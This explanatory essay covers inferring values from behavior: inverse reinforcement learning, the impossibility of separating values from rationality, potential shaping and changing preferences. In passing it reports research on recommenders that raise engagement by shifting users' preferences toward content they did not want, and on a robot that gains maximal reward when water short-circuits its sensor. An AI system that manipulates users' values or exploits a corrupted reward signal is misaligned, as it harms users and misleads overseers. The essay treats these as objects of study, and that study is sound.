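# Can behavior reveal whether a person's values have changed?

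## What is inferred from behavior, and when data cannot settle it

Economists, psychologists and designers of AI systems often try to infer what people value from what they do, such as what they buy, which routes they travel and what they click. Economists developed dynamic discrete choice methods for this, and computer scientists developed inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two use nearly the same mathematics. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

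People's values change, though much of this work treats them as fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that values differ between generations and shift over a life, that hunger alters what seems worth having, and that people often come to like an option more because they chose it. But a person's choices can also change while their values stay the same, because they learned something, grew careless, or met a new screen layout that makes one option easier to pick. The question is whether behavior can show which of these caused the change.

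### The terms

A policy describes what a person does in every situation, including how often they pick each option when their choices vary. Perfect observation of behavior could reveal only the person's policy. A reward function represents what the person values by giving a score to each action in each situation.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function (what a person values) into a policy (how the person acts), including every bias and error. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are a decomposition of it. The same policy can have more than one decomposition. For example, a man who loses to his daughter at chess every Sunday may want to win but play badly, or he may want her to win and lose on purpose.

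Beliefs are the probabilities a person assigns to facts and to the consequences of actions. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the planner's defects, while Rawat and Rust list beliefs as a separate item alongside rewards. Listing them separately is more useful here because learning a fact is different from coming to want something else.

Describing values that change takes more than one reward function. A reward path is a sequence of reward functions, one for each period. Preference dynamics are the rule by which the reward function changes with time, experience or outside influence.

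A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind, under stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data of that kind. Choosing between them requires a tie-breaking assumption, a premise that does not come from the data.

### A shift in behavior, and a rule for reading it

Suppose a recommender, a system that selects content for its users, repeatedly offers one user a choice between a long article and a short clip. The user picks the article 80% of the time in week 1 and 60% of the time in week 10.

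With ten choices a week, a drop from 80% to 60% would mean eight articles and then six, a difference that chance could easily produce. With a thousand choices a week, the same drop is ten times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. More data of the same kind can therefore settle whether the user's behavior changed, but not why.

To get from choice shares to values, an analyst needs a rule linking them. The most common is the logit rule, which computer scientists know as softmax or Boltzmann rationality. Write Δ for the value gap, meaning the article's worth to the user minus the clip's. At each choice some passing influence raises or lowers the appeal of each option, and the user takes whichever then stands higher. If these influences are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution) with spread σ, then

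P(article) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

The odds that the user chooses the article are the probability of that choice divided by the probability of choosing the clip. The natural logarithm of these odds, the log-odds, equals Δ/σ. As the noise σ shrinks toward zero, the probability that the user chooses the more valuable option approaches 1, and as σ grows, it approaches 1/2.

The noise can be interpreted in different ways. Rawat and Rust note that economists usually attribute it to circumstances the person sees but the observer does not, while an early Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning treats it as error. Below, "noise" covers both.

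The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 in week 1 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in week 10. The weekly shares provide no other information about the user's mind.

### Four explanations that fit exactly

A slightly fuller rule adds a default, a pull toward one option that has nothing to do with its worth:

log-odds = default + Δ/σ.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses this form with an attention multiplier in place of 1/σ, so halving attention has the same effect as doubling the noise. If week 1 has no default and a noise level of 1, at least four explanations fit the fall to 0.405 exactly.

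| What changed | Week 1 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Values: the gap between article and clip | 1.386 | 0.405 |
| Noise, with the gap still 1.386 | 1 | 3.42 |
| Believed chance that an article is good | 0.597 | 0.351 |
| Default toward clips, with the gap still 1.386 | 0 | 0.98 |

On the values explanation, the user simply cares less for articles relative to clips than before.

On the noise explanation, the user wants articles as much as ever but chooses less carefully. A 3.42-fold increase in noise would account for the change, since 1.386 divided by 3.42 is 0.405. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which utility stays fixed and noise depends on how long the person has to decide. Its example is a person choosing among QR codes who earns a euro for every black square in the chosen code. With unlimited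 time the person picks the code with the most black squares, but with no time to look, the choice depends on which code catches the eye. The person wants more euros just as much at every deadline. A factor of 3.42 is not unreasonably large. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. How sharply choices followed the true difference varied sixfold between participants. Because this variation is between people rather than within one person over ten weeks, it is evidence only about whether a factor of that size is reasonable.

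Under the belief explanation, suppose a good article is worth 4 to the user, a bad one is worth nothing, and the extra time and effort an article takes, compared with a clip, subtracts 1. The gap is then 4p − 1, where p is the user's estimate of the chance that an article is good. If p falls from 0.597 to 0.351, the gap falls from 1.386 to 0.405. The 4 and the 1 have not changed, so the user values a good article exactly as before but expects fewer articles to be good.

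A default of 0.98 toward clips could come from autoplay or a larger thumbnail. In the tilted-bar experiment, each extra second of looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, but people may also look longer at a bar they are already about to choose.

The list could be longer than four, because each week supplies only one number for four unknowns (gap, noise, belief and default), and any combination that gives 0.405 fits the data. The data don't even show in which direction the user's values moved. The user may have come to like articles more, raising the gap to 2, while a default of 1.595 toward clips more than cancelled the gain. Xing proves more generally that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults makes them fit the observed choices perfectly.

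Xing also distinguishes having too little data from having the wrong kind. If attention is known and there is no default, the number of choices needed to tell which of two options a person values more grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenfold drop in attention means about a hundred times as many choices are needed. That is a lot of data, but an analyst can collect it. If attention is unknown, each further choice between the same options adds information only about the product of attention and the value gap, so no number of such choices can separate the two.

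A different kind of choice might help distinguish the explanations. If, in week 10, the designer adds an extra to the article that is worth exactly 1 to the user, the predicted choices depend on the noise. If noise is still 1, the log-odds rise to 1.405 and the user picks the article 80% of the time. If noise has grown to 3.42, the log-odds rise only to 0.70 and the user picks it 67% of the time. This test separates the noise explanation from the other three but cannot distinguish those three from each other. It also assumes that the extra is worth 1, which is a claim about the user's values. Observing more situations therefore helps only with assumptions like this. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without them, even perfect knowledge of the whole policy does not determine the reward function.

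### Which ambiguities do harm

Some reward functions differ only in their units and zero point, so behavior cannot distinguish them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of four situations with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtract 1 from each and divide by 3, and the rewards become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent who maximizes reward behaves identically under both lists in every possible environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. In what they call experimental unidentifiability, two reward functions differ in substance but lead to the same behavior in the environments observed so far. A well-chosen new environment can expose that difference, provided the agent acts optimally.

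The logit rule also has a units problem, because multiplying the value gap and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. *logitr* (2022), which documents a software package for fitting such models, notes that infinitely many combinations of utility weights and noise therefore produce the same choices. The usual remedy, according to *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026), is to fix the scale of the noise and estimate everything else relative to it.

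Setting the noise to 1 is a harmless choice of units within a single week, but not when comparing two weeks. An analyst who sets it to 1 in both week 1 and week 10 assumes that the user's care in choosing did not change. With no default in the model, the analyst must then attribute the whole fall in log-odds to the value gap. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) contains a simpler version of this problem, in which a researcher who does not know the noise scale cannot tell a set of coefficients from the same coefficients divided by that scale. Fixing the noise therefore settles by assumption whether care or values changed, which is easy to miss because it is standard practice.

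*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general criterion. Ambiguity about a reward function is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result when used for that purpose. All four explanations give 60% for next week's clicks on an unchanged screen, so we can predict those clicks without choosing among them. But the decision whether to turn off autoplay depends on which explanation is right, because the user will return to 80% if autoplay was the default that caused the drop and stay at 60% otherwise.

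Even when the planner and the beliefs are known, a change of environment can reveal differences that earlier behavior did not show. Suppose one reader enjoys articles for themselves and another reads them for the discussion that follows. While every article opens a discussion, the two may click on the same articles. If the discussions are closed, the first reader continues and the second stops. More generally, Rawat and Rust explain that an analyst can move part of a payoff from a later situation to the act that leads there without changing the policy in the observed environment, but the original and altered reward functions may imply different behavior once the consequences of acts change.

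### When the system may have caused the shift

A recommender also chooses what the user sees, so it may have caused the change it records. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which the content shown to users affected their behavior, mood, beliefs and preferences. If the recommender caused the drop from 80% to 60%, each of the four explanations describes a different effect it may have had on this user.

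The app may have taught the user how good its articles are. If only 35% are good and the user has found this out, the shift toward clips serves the user's values better than the old choices did, and the useful response is to find better articles. If the user's estimate is too pessimistic, accurate previews would help more. The app may instead have tired the user, who now taps without much thought but still prefers articles by the same margin. Showing more clips would then serve the user poorly. The app may also have nudged the user with a layout that favors clips, which a designer can easily change. Or it may have changed what the user values, and then the designer has to ask whether the preferences from week 1 or week 10 should count.

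In research on recommenders, user fatigue usually means weariness with repetitive suggestions, however relevant they are. *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) lists how to identify it from records of what users saw as an open question. Such fatigue makes articles less appealing, perhaps only for a while, and need not make choices noisier. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) treat users' quick boredom with very similar content as a sign that their preferences have shifted somewhat. A user who wants a rest from articles and one who no longer cares for them can behave the same way for weeks.

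The distinction matters even more because a system that maximizes engagement over time can increase it by changing its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by Bob's original values, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total always shows him conspiracy theories. The model combines Bob's preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state", which is enough to show the incentive but does not distinguish persuading Bob with evidence from changing what he cares about.

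To estimate such shifts before a recommender is deployed, Carroll and colleagues (2022) assume that the rule linking preferences to choices is known. Applied to the article and the clip, with the noise fixed at 1 and no term for beliefs or defaults, that assumption would yield the same estimate in all four cases, a preference shift of 0.98 away from articles. A penalty on preference shifts would then be as large for a system that had truthfully informed its user as for one that had changed the user's values.

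## Why values and rationality cannot be separated

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an AI system already knows a person's whole policy and how the environment responds to every action, which is more than any real observer could know. The system can predict everything the person will do, so watching longer would add nothing, but it still has to work out what the person values.

In their set-up, a person follows a policy π that always gives the same action in a given situation, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). A decomposition (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The reward function stays fixed throughout, and letting it change would only add ways to fit the person's policy.

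### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, so behavior alone cannot exclude any reward function.

In the following small case, every reward function fits the user's behavior under the same number of planners, so none is a better guess than the others. Suppose a user opens an app once in the morning and once in the evening, picks an article or a clip each time, and gives each option a score of 0 or 1 at each time of day. There are then 4 possible policies, 16 possible reward functions, and 4^16 planners, or about 4.3 billion. The user reads an article in the morning and watches a clip in the evening. For each of the 16 reward functions, a quarter of the planners return that policy. An observer who considers all planners equally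 likely therefore learns nothing about the user's values from this behavior.

To learn anything, the observer must assume, before looking at the data, that some planners are more likely than others. The data will not correct that assumption because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two explanations that predict the same behavior never change in relative probability. If the observer starts out thinking that the user is three times as likely to enjoy articles as to read them from empty habit, and both explanations predict the same policy, the odds stay at three to one no matter how much behavior the observer sees.

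### Three decompositions nobody would accept

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy at all. For the app's user they look like this.

| Planner | Morning scores (article, clip) | Evening scores (article, clip) | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Article in the morning and clip in the evening, whatever the scores |
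| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | The option with the highest immediate score |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The option with the lowest immediate score |

Under the indifferent planner, the user wants nothing and acts from fixed routine, so a system using this account would have no basis for helping. Under the greedy planner, the user wants exactly what they already do and never makes a mistake, so a helpful system would preserve every habit, including the bad ones. Under the anti-greedy planner, the user dislikes whatever they do and always picks the worse option, so a helpful system would reverse the user's choices, serving clips in the morning and articles in the evening.

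The anti-greedy case generalizes. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that produces, for each reward function R, the policy p produces for −R. If (p, R) fits a policy, then so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. So for every sensible account of a person's behavior, another fits equally well in which the person wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it.

### What a wrong guess can cost

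Regret is the value that a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V*(R) for the most that any policy could expect. Then Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R). If π is now the policy of a system trying to serve the person, Armstrong and Mindermann's bound is

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

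Whatever the system does, some reward function fits the person's behavior and makes the system's regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

The bound comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They study agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. Their proof pairs each true reward function R, scaled from 0 to 1, with its mirror image 1 − R. If the signal can be wrong in any way, both can produce the same observed rewards, so the robot acts identically in both cases. If it collects a true total of G over t steps under R, it collects t − G under the mirror image. If the best and worst possible totals under R are M and m, the best total under the mirror image is t − m. The robot's regret is therefore M − G under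 R and G − m under the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m.

Suppose the system in the app picks the user's morning item. If it always picks the article, it may lose 2 points a day, because the article may be worth −1 and the clip 1. Always picking the clip carries the same risk. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point a day, half as much. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem and a similar example, in which an agent can do no better than alternate between two states and lose half the attainable value.

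The bound applies to the worst case and does not predict what a typical system would lose. Armstrong and Mindermann describe near-maximal regret in their introduction, but this theorem guarantees only half the maximum. The theorem also requires every reward function to remain possible. Everitt and colleagues call their own result unsurprising for this reason, since allowing every kind of error leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one.

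Even a modest assumption about the planner can greatly reduce the loss. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) collect all the reward functions that the data and assumptions allow, then choose the action whose worst loss across that set is smallest. Suppose the app's designer assumes that the user's own morning choice never loses them more than 0.4 points. Copying the user then loses at most 0.4, and showing a clip on one morning in six, chosen at random, lowers the worst expected loss to about 0.33. Without the assumption, that figure was 1. The designer has no new data, so the whole improvement depends on whether the assumption is true.

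### Why more environments need not help

New environments can help in Amin and Singh's work because the agent acts optimally, so each choice limits what the reward function can be. If the user picks the article over the clip, the article must be worth at least as much to the user as the clip.

Suppose the designer offers the user money to pick the clip in the morning, and the user switches when the payment passes 30 cents. If the user is rational, the article is worth 30 cents more to them than the clip. But a user who prefers the clip by 30 cents, dislikes money and always picks the worse option would switch at the same point. So would an indifferent user whose routine includes switching at 30 cents. Without an assumption about the planner, the experiment only shows what the user does in more situations. Since the planner-reward pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behavior in every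 environment, no series of such experiments can distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask whether it would help to look inside the person's head. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, a line of code that estimates her chances from the cards would suggest that she wants the money, and one that estimates them from Bob's manner would suggest that she wants to flatter him. But anyone reading the program must already know that a variable named "chance of winning" stands for the chance of winning, and the parts of a brain have no such labels.

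### Whether simplicity can choose

The anti-greedy account of the user seems contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler theories that fit equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule is enough to escape many "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method of learning works without assumptions. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann claim that it is not enough here.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. This length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible decomposition has the name "0" and every other decomposition needs an enormous program. To exclude such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations take little code:

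- running a planner on a reward function to get a policy
- turning a policy into a planner that always returns it, or into a reward function that scores 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- attaching a zero reward function or a greedy planner
- putting a minus sign in front of both planner and reward function.

Let c be the most that the required combinations of these operations can add to a program's length. They acknowledge that it is a matter of intuition how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable.

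If the shortest decomposition that fits the person is k bits long, then each degenerate decomposition is at most k + c bits long. This is because running the shortest one gives the policy, and a few more operations turn the policy into any of the degenerate ones. Negating both the planner and the reward function also adds at most c bits, and negating them again restores the original, so (p, R) and its mirror image (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c. Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any reasonable language.

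Occam's razor could still rule out the degenerate decompositions even if their length is close to the minimum. A common way to formalize Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. If the sensible decomposition were the shortest and the degenerate ones were 20 bits longer, Occam's razor would pick the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that the sensible decomposition is well above the minimum length. They argue for this but do not prove it, and they label it a conjecture.

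They argue partly that a sensible decomposition contains a lot of information about bias. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible decomposition has to specify the size of every such effect, whereas the degenerate ones imply either no error anywhere or the same error everywhere. This shows that the sensible decomposition is long, but a person's policy is long too, and stating a bias once may be the shortest way to describe the thousands of choices it affects.

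They also point out that thinkers have searched for thousands of years for a simple rule that divides behavior into values and errors, and haven't found one. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists, since physicists also lack a complete theory of nature and few of them conclude that its laws are complicated. Disagreement about what counts as an error is better evidence. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people who considered a well-known puzzle about gambles disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people who see the same behavior disagree about which parts of it are errors, the behavior probably doesn't make the division obvious, although a shortest program might still determine it.

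The mirror-image problem remains even if the conjecture is false. A program that searches for the lowest score is about as long as one that searches for the highest. The programming language may then determine whether (p, R) or (−p, −R) is a few bits shorter, in which case the difference is not evidence about the person.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length still doesn't rule out the degenerate decompositions, though for the greedy and anti-greedy ones the planner must be able to read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three but still allow hybrids, such as one in which a user reads in the morning purely from routine and watches clips in the evening because watching them is their only goal. In a note introducing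 Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, the AI researcher Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and is only suggestive about regularization, the complexity penalties engineers use in practice.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy instead accepts a goal as an explanation of behavior only if the goal is much simpler than any policy that achieves it equally well. This excludes the greedy decomposition, whose reward function is as complicated as the policy. Kosoy conjectured that a sufficiently goal-directed policy would have essentially one goal. In the discussion of *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, a reader asked about changing the goal only in circumstances the policy never brings about. Kosoy agreed that this makes the conjecture false as stated and suggested repairs. Even a repaired version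 would have to assume that people are good at getting what they want to exclude the mirror image.

### How people read one another

People constantly infer each other's values, and they seem to do it well. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. People can know this without having seen how the cousin behaves around scorpions.

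Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are tie-breaking assumptions as defined earlier. De Font-Reaulx's own explanation supports their reply. In it, people infer that the cousin dislikes whatever threatens health because they assume that the cousin values health and is reasonably rational, and the cousin's rationality is an assumption about the planner.

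Successful prediction does not show that the assumption is true. If we predict that the cousin will run from the scorpion, and the cousin runs, we still can't tell which decomposition is right, because every decomposition that fits the cousin's policy gives the same prediction. Asking the cousin doesn't help either, because the answer is also behavior, and a mirror-image cousin would give the same answer.

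Armstrong and Mindermann write that people do not learn these assumptions from observations, but their theorem shows only that people cannot learn them from behavior alone. We also know from our own experience what it is like to want something and to make a mistake, and we may suppose that other people are similar. That is still an assumption, but a less arbitrary one than the word "normative" suggests. It also works better for some questions than for others. Almost everyone would agree about the scorpion, but people might disagree about whether someone watching clips at midnight is enjoying the evening or failing to stop.

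How much observers need to assume is still in dispute. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one commenter describes picking up a knife and making a sandwich when self-injury was equally possible. The commenter argues that this single case counts against the anti-rational account, and that a few more obvious tests might exclude most of the other absurd accounts. Armstrong answers that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but that a great many others are simpler than the sensible one. By the time the tests have excluded them all, their designer has in effect written the sensible reward function by hand. Neither shows how many tests it would take. Both accept that some assumption is necessary, and the knife test already depends on the assumption that people do not want to stab themselves.

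Later researchers have mostly accepted the theorem and looked for ways around it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the need for further structure among the limitations of models that treat people as rational apart from noise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Armstrong and Mindermann's problem as learning the reward function and the model of behavior together from a single stream of data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) changes the problem by adding a second kind of data, examples of behavior whose true rewards are known. A system trained on these examples learns to infer rewards directly from behavior. The paper proves that with enough examples the method makes the best inference the behavior allows, even from very poor performances, provided that the link between rewards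 and behavior is the same in training and in use.

In a simulated robot task, the experimenter knows the reward because they set it, but nobody has a comparable record of what the app's user values. A designer could give people tasks with known payoffs to learn what kinds of mistakes they make, but would then have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when choosing what to read at home.

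## Extending the impossibility to values that change over time

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their theorem for a fixed reward function, but it extends easily to changing values. Suppose an observer knows a person's policy in each of T periods, π₁ to π_T. Take any sequence of reward functions, R₁ to R_T. Since some planner turns any given reward function into any given policy, each period has a planner p_t with p_t(R_t) = π_t. Any sequence of policies is therefore compatible with any sequence of reward functions, whether the reward functions change or stay the same.

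In particular, constant values always fit, because changes in the planner can account for every change in behavior. On this account, the person has always wanted the same things, and only how well they pursue them has changed. Constant rationality also always fits, because the greedy planner can stay the same while the reward function changes to match what the person does in each period. More generally, a planner can be any rule for turning reward functions into policies, so a single planner can fit any reward path that never pairs the same reward function with two different policies. When behavior changes, the observer can rule out only the possibility that the planner and the reward function both stayed the same.

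Unchanged behavior is compatible with any change in values. If (p, R) fits a person's policy every week, so does an account that uses (p, R) through week 5 and its negation (−p, −R) from week 6. In the second account, the person's values and rationality both reversed, and the reversals cancelled out. In a less contrived case, a user comes to like articles more just as a new layout makes clips easier to pick, and the two effects offset each other.

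Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting already covers behavior that depends on the past, because an analyst can include the whole history in the description of a situation. Choosing in week 1 and choosing in week 10 then become different situations, and a single reward function can score articles high in one and low in the other, so under that description the user's values never changed. Similarly, a reward function defined over meals changes during the day, while one defined over both meals and levels of hunger may not. Whether values changed therefore depends partly on what the analyst includes in the situation. If the situation includes the date, values can never change, so the discussion below leaves the date out.

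### The sequence a, a, b

Suppose the user opens the app on three evenings and picks an article on the first two and a clip on the third (a, a, b). There are only two possible reward functions: R_a scores the article 1 and the clip 0, and R_b scores the article 0 and the clip 1. The planner is either greedy or anti-greedy. Four accounts fit the sequence with a single change of reward function or planner.

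| What changed | Evening 1: a | Evening 2: a | Evening 3: b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, under the greedy planner | greedy, R_a | greedy, R_a | greedy, R_b |
| Values, under the anti-greedy planner | anti-greedy, R_b | anti-greedy, R_b | anti-greedy, R_a |
| Planner, with R_a throughout | greedy, R_a | greedy, R_a | anti-greedy, R_a |
| Planner, with R_b throughout | anti-greedy, R_b | anti-greedy, R_b | greedy, R_b |

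Four more accounts fit, but in each, the planner and the values both reverse between evenings 1 and 2, making three changes in all. An observer who prefers accounts with few changes can discard those four and conclude that something changed between evenings 2 and 3. But the observer can't use this preference to tell whether the values or the planner changed, because every row of the table has exactly one change.

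The problem does not depend on the anti-greedy planner, which is far-fetched. On evening 3, the app may have started a clip automatically and the user may have let it run. A planner that accepts whatever starts playing also fits the behavior with R_a throughout, and it too requires only one change.

A longer record adds to the ambiguity, because each further switch between articles and clips requires one more change, in either the values or the planner. After n switches, 2^(n+1) accounts fit the behavior with the minimum number of changes, so there are 2,048 after ten switches.

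Assuming that values change more often than planners reverse would favor a change in values as the explanation for the switch on evening 3, but the user's behavior cannot confirm that assumption. Suppose values reverse between one evening and the next with probability 0.1, and the planner reverses independently with probability 0.01. A change in values is then 11 times as likely as a change of planner to explain the switch. The user's behavior switches whenever exactly one of the two reverses, which happens with probability 0.1 + 0.01 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.108. Observing unlimited evenings would reveal that probability, but exchanging the two rates gives the same probability and the same pattern of switches, while making a change of planner 11 times as likely as a change in values.

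### Ambiguity with a known planner

Now suppose the observer knows that the user plans ahead correctly and chooses by the logit rule with a noise level of 1. If a choice has no later consequences, its log-odds can fall only if the value gap between the options shrank. When choices have later consequences, a constant reward function and a changing one can still produce the same behavior.

Suppose the app runs for three evenings. On the mornings after the first two, users who read the previous evening's article meet to discuss it. The user picks the article with probability 73% on evenings 1 and 2 and 27% on evening 3. At least two accounts fit these probabilities. In one, the user's values are constant. The effort of reading makes an article worth 1 less than a clip, but joining a discussion is worth 2. In the other, the user gets nothing from the discussions, and the worth of the article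 itself changes.

| Evening | Constant values: reading plus discussion | Changing values: article minus clip | Probability of picking the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 | 27% |

Potential shaping is the operation that turns one of these accounts into the other. Attach a number ψ_t(s), called a potential, to each situation s in each period t. Write P_tψ_{t+1} for the potential a person can expect in the next period, given their current situation and action. Potential shaping adds

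ψ_t − P_tψ_{t+1}

to the reward in period t, with ψ equal to zero after the last period. In the example, ψ is 2 for a user who read the previous evening's article and 0 for one who did not. Start from the account with changing values. On evenings 1 and 2, shaping takes 2 away from reading, which turns a gap of 1 into −1, and gives the 2 back the next day as the worth of the discussion. Nothing follows evening 3, so its gap stays at −1. The result is the account with constant values.

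The two terms cancel, so behavior stays the same. In the last period, shaping adds ψ_T(s) to the reward of every action available in situation s. This leaves the choice between actions unchanged and raises the value of being in s by ψ_T(s). One period earlier, each action's immediate reward falls by the expected potential of the next situation, and its future value rises by the same amount. The net change is ψ_{T−1}(s), which is again the same for every action. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to period 1.

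Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for people who plan and choose in this way, two reward paths produce the same policies in a given environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping. The remaining ambiguity is much smaller than the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and new environments can reduce it. As with the two readers described earlier, cancelling the discussions before evening 1 would tell the two accounts apart. But an analyst who waits until evening 3 to cancel them learns nothing about evening 1. When values may be changing, each test gives information only about the values a person has at the time, so the analyst would need several environments within a single period.

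Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that economists usually remove the ambiguity with an anchor action. The analyst assumes that the reward of this action is known in every situation, and commonly sets it to zero. In a well-known model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and the analyst specifies its cost in advance. Only one reward function is then consistent with the person's policy, the discount factor and the way actions change situations. Kang describes the anchor as a normalization and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent.

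However, the anchor can determine whether the analyst concludes that values changed. Suppose the analyst sets the reward for watching a clip to zero on every evening, whether or not the user read an article the evening before. This rules out the account with constant values, in which a user who joined the discussion that morning has a reward of 2 even if they watch a clip that evening. That leaves only the account with changing values. The analyst would then report that the user turned against articles on evening 3, even though the records also fit a user whose values never changed.

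### Choosing one reward path

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose among the reward paths that fit. They start from a known result about noisy planners. If a sequence of policies gives every action some chance, an analyst can assign any number to each situation in each period as the total future value the person expects from it, and exactly one reward path will produce those policies with those future values. In the three-evening example, the user either did or did not read the previous article, so there are two possible situations each evening and the analyst can choose six numbers freely.

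Shehab and colleagues choose the path on which the reward function changes the fewest times, citing Occam's razor. Their algorithm works backward from the last period. It finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward function can explain, starts a new stretch where that fails, and continues to the beginning. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes and that the computing time stays manageable as problems grow. Economists have similarly calculated the smallest number of taste changes that can explain consumers' purchases.

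The smallest number of switches for the app's user is zero, because the account with the discussions explains all three evenings with one reward function. The fewest-switches rule therefore implies that the user's values stayed constant, while the anchor action implied that they changed. Both conventions are reasonable, and they start from the same behavior and the same known planner.

The rule may not even show when a change happened. Suppose the app runs for a fourth evening, with another discussion on the morning before it, and the user again picks the article 27% of the time. No constant reward function fits all four evenings, but one with a single switch does, at either of two points. The user may have liked articles for themselves on evenings 1 and 2 and disliked them on evenings 3 and 4. Or the user may have disliked reading throughout and enjoyed discussions until evening 3, when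 they foresaw that the next morning's discussion would no longer interest them. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm returns the earliest possible date for each switch, which here is between evenings 2 and 3. In the sequence a, a, b, the date was certain only because those planners did not look ahead.

The later date requires the user to foresee a change in their own values. Shehab and colleagues' model includes this foresight, since a person's plans in one period use the reward functions of all later periods. The methods developed for animals instead assume that at each moment the animal plans as if its current reward function will last. An analyst therefore has to decide how values may change and also assume either that the person or animal foresees the change or that it doesn't.

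### Methods for animals whose goals change

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let an animal's rewards drift. They describe the reward in each place as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps". One map might put all the reward at a water port, and another might put it all at home. The maps stay fixed while their weights follow a random walk,

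α_{k,t} = α_{k,t−1} + ε_k,

where α_{k,t} is the weight on map k at time t and ε_k is a random step drawn from a normal distribution. Small steps express the belief that thirst, hunger and fatigue change slowly compared with the time between decisions. The maps also save a great deal of estimation. For 127 places and 500 moments, a separate reward for every place at every moment would require 63,500 numbers, while two maps with changing weights require 1,254.

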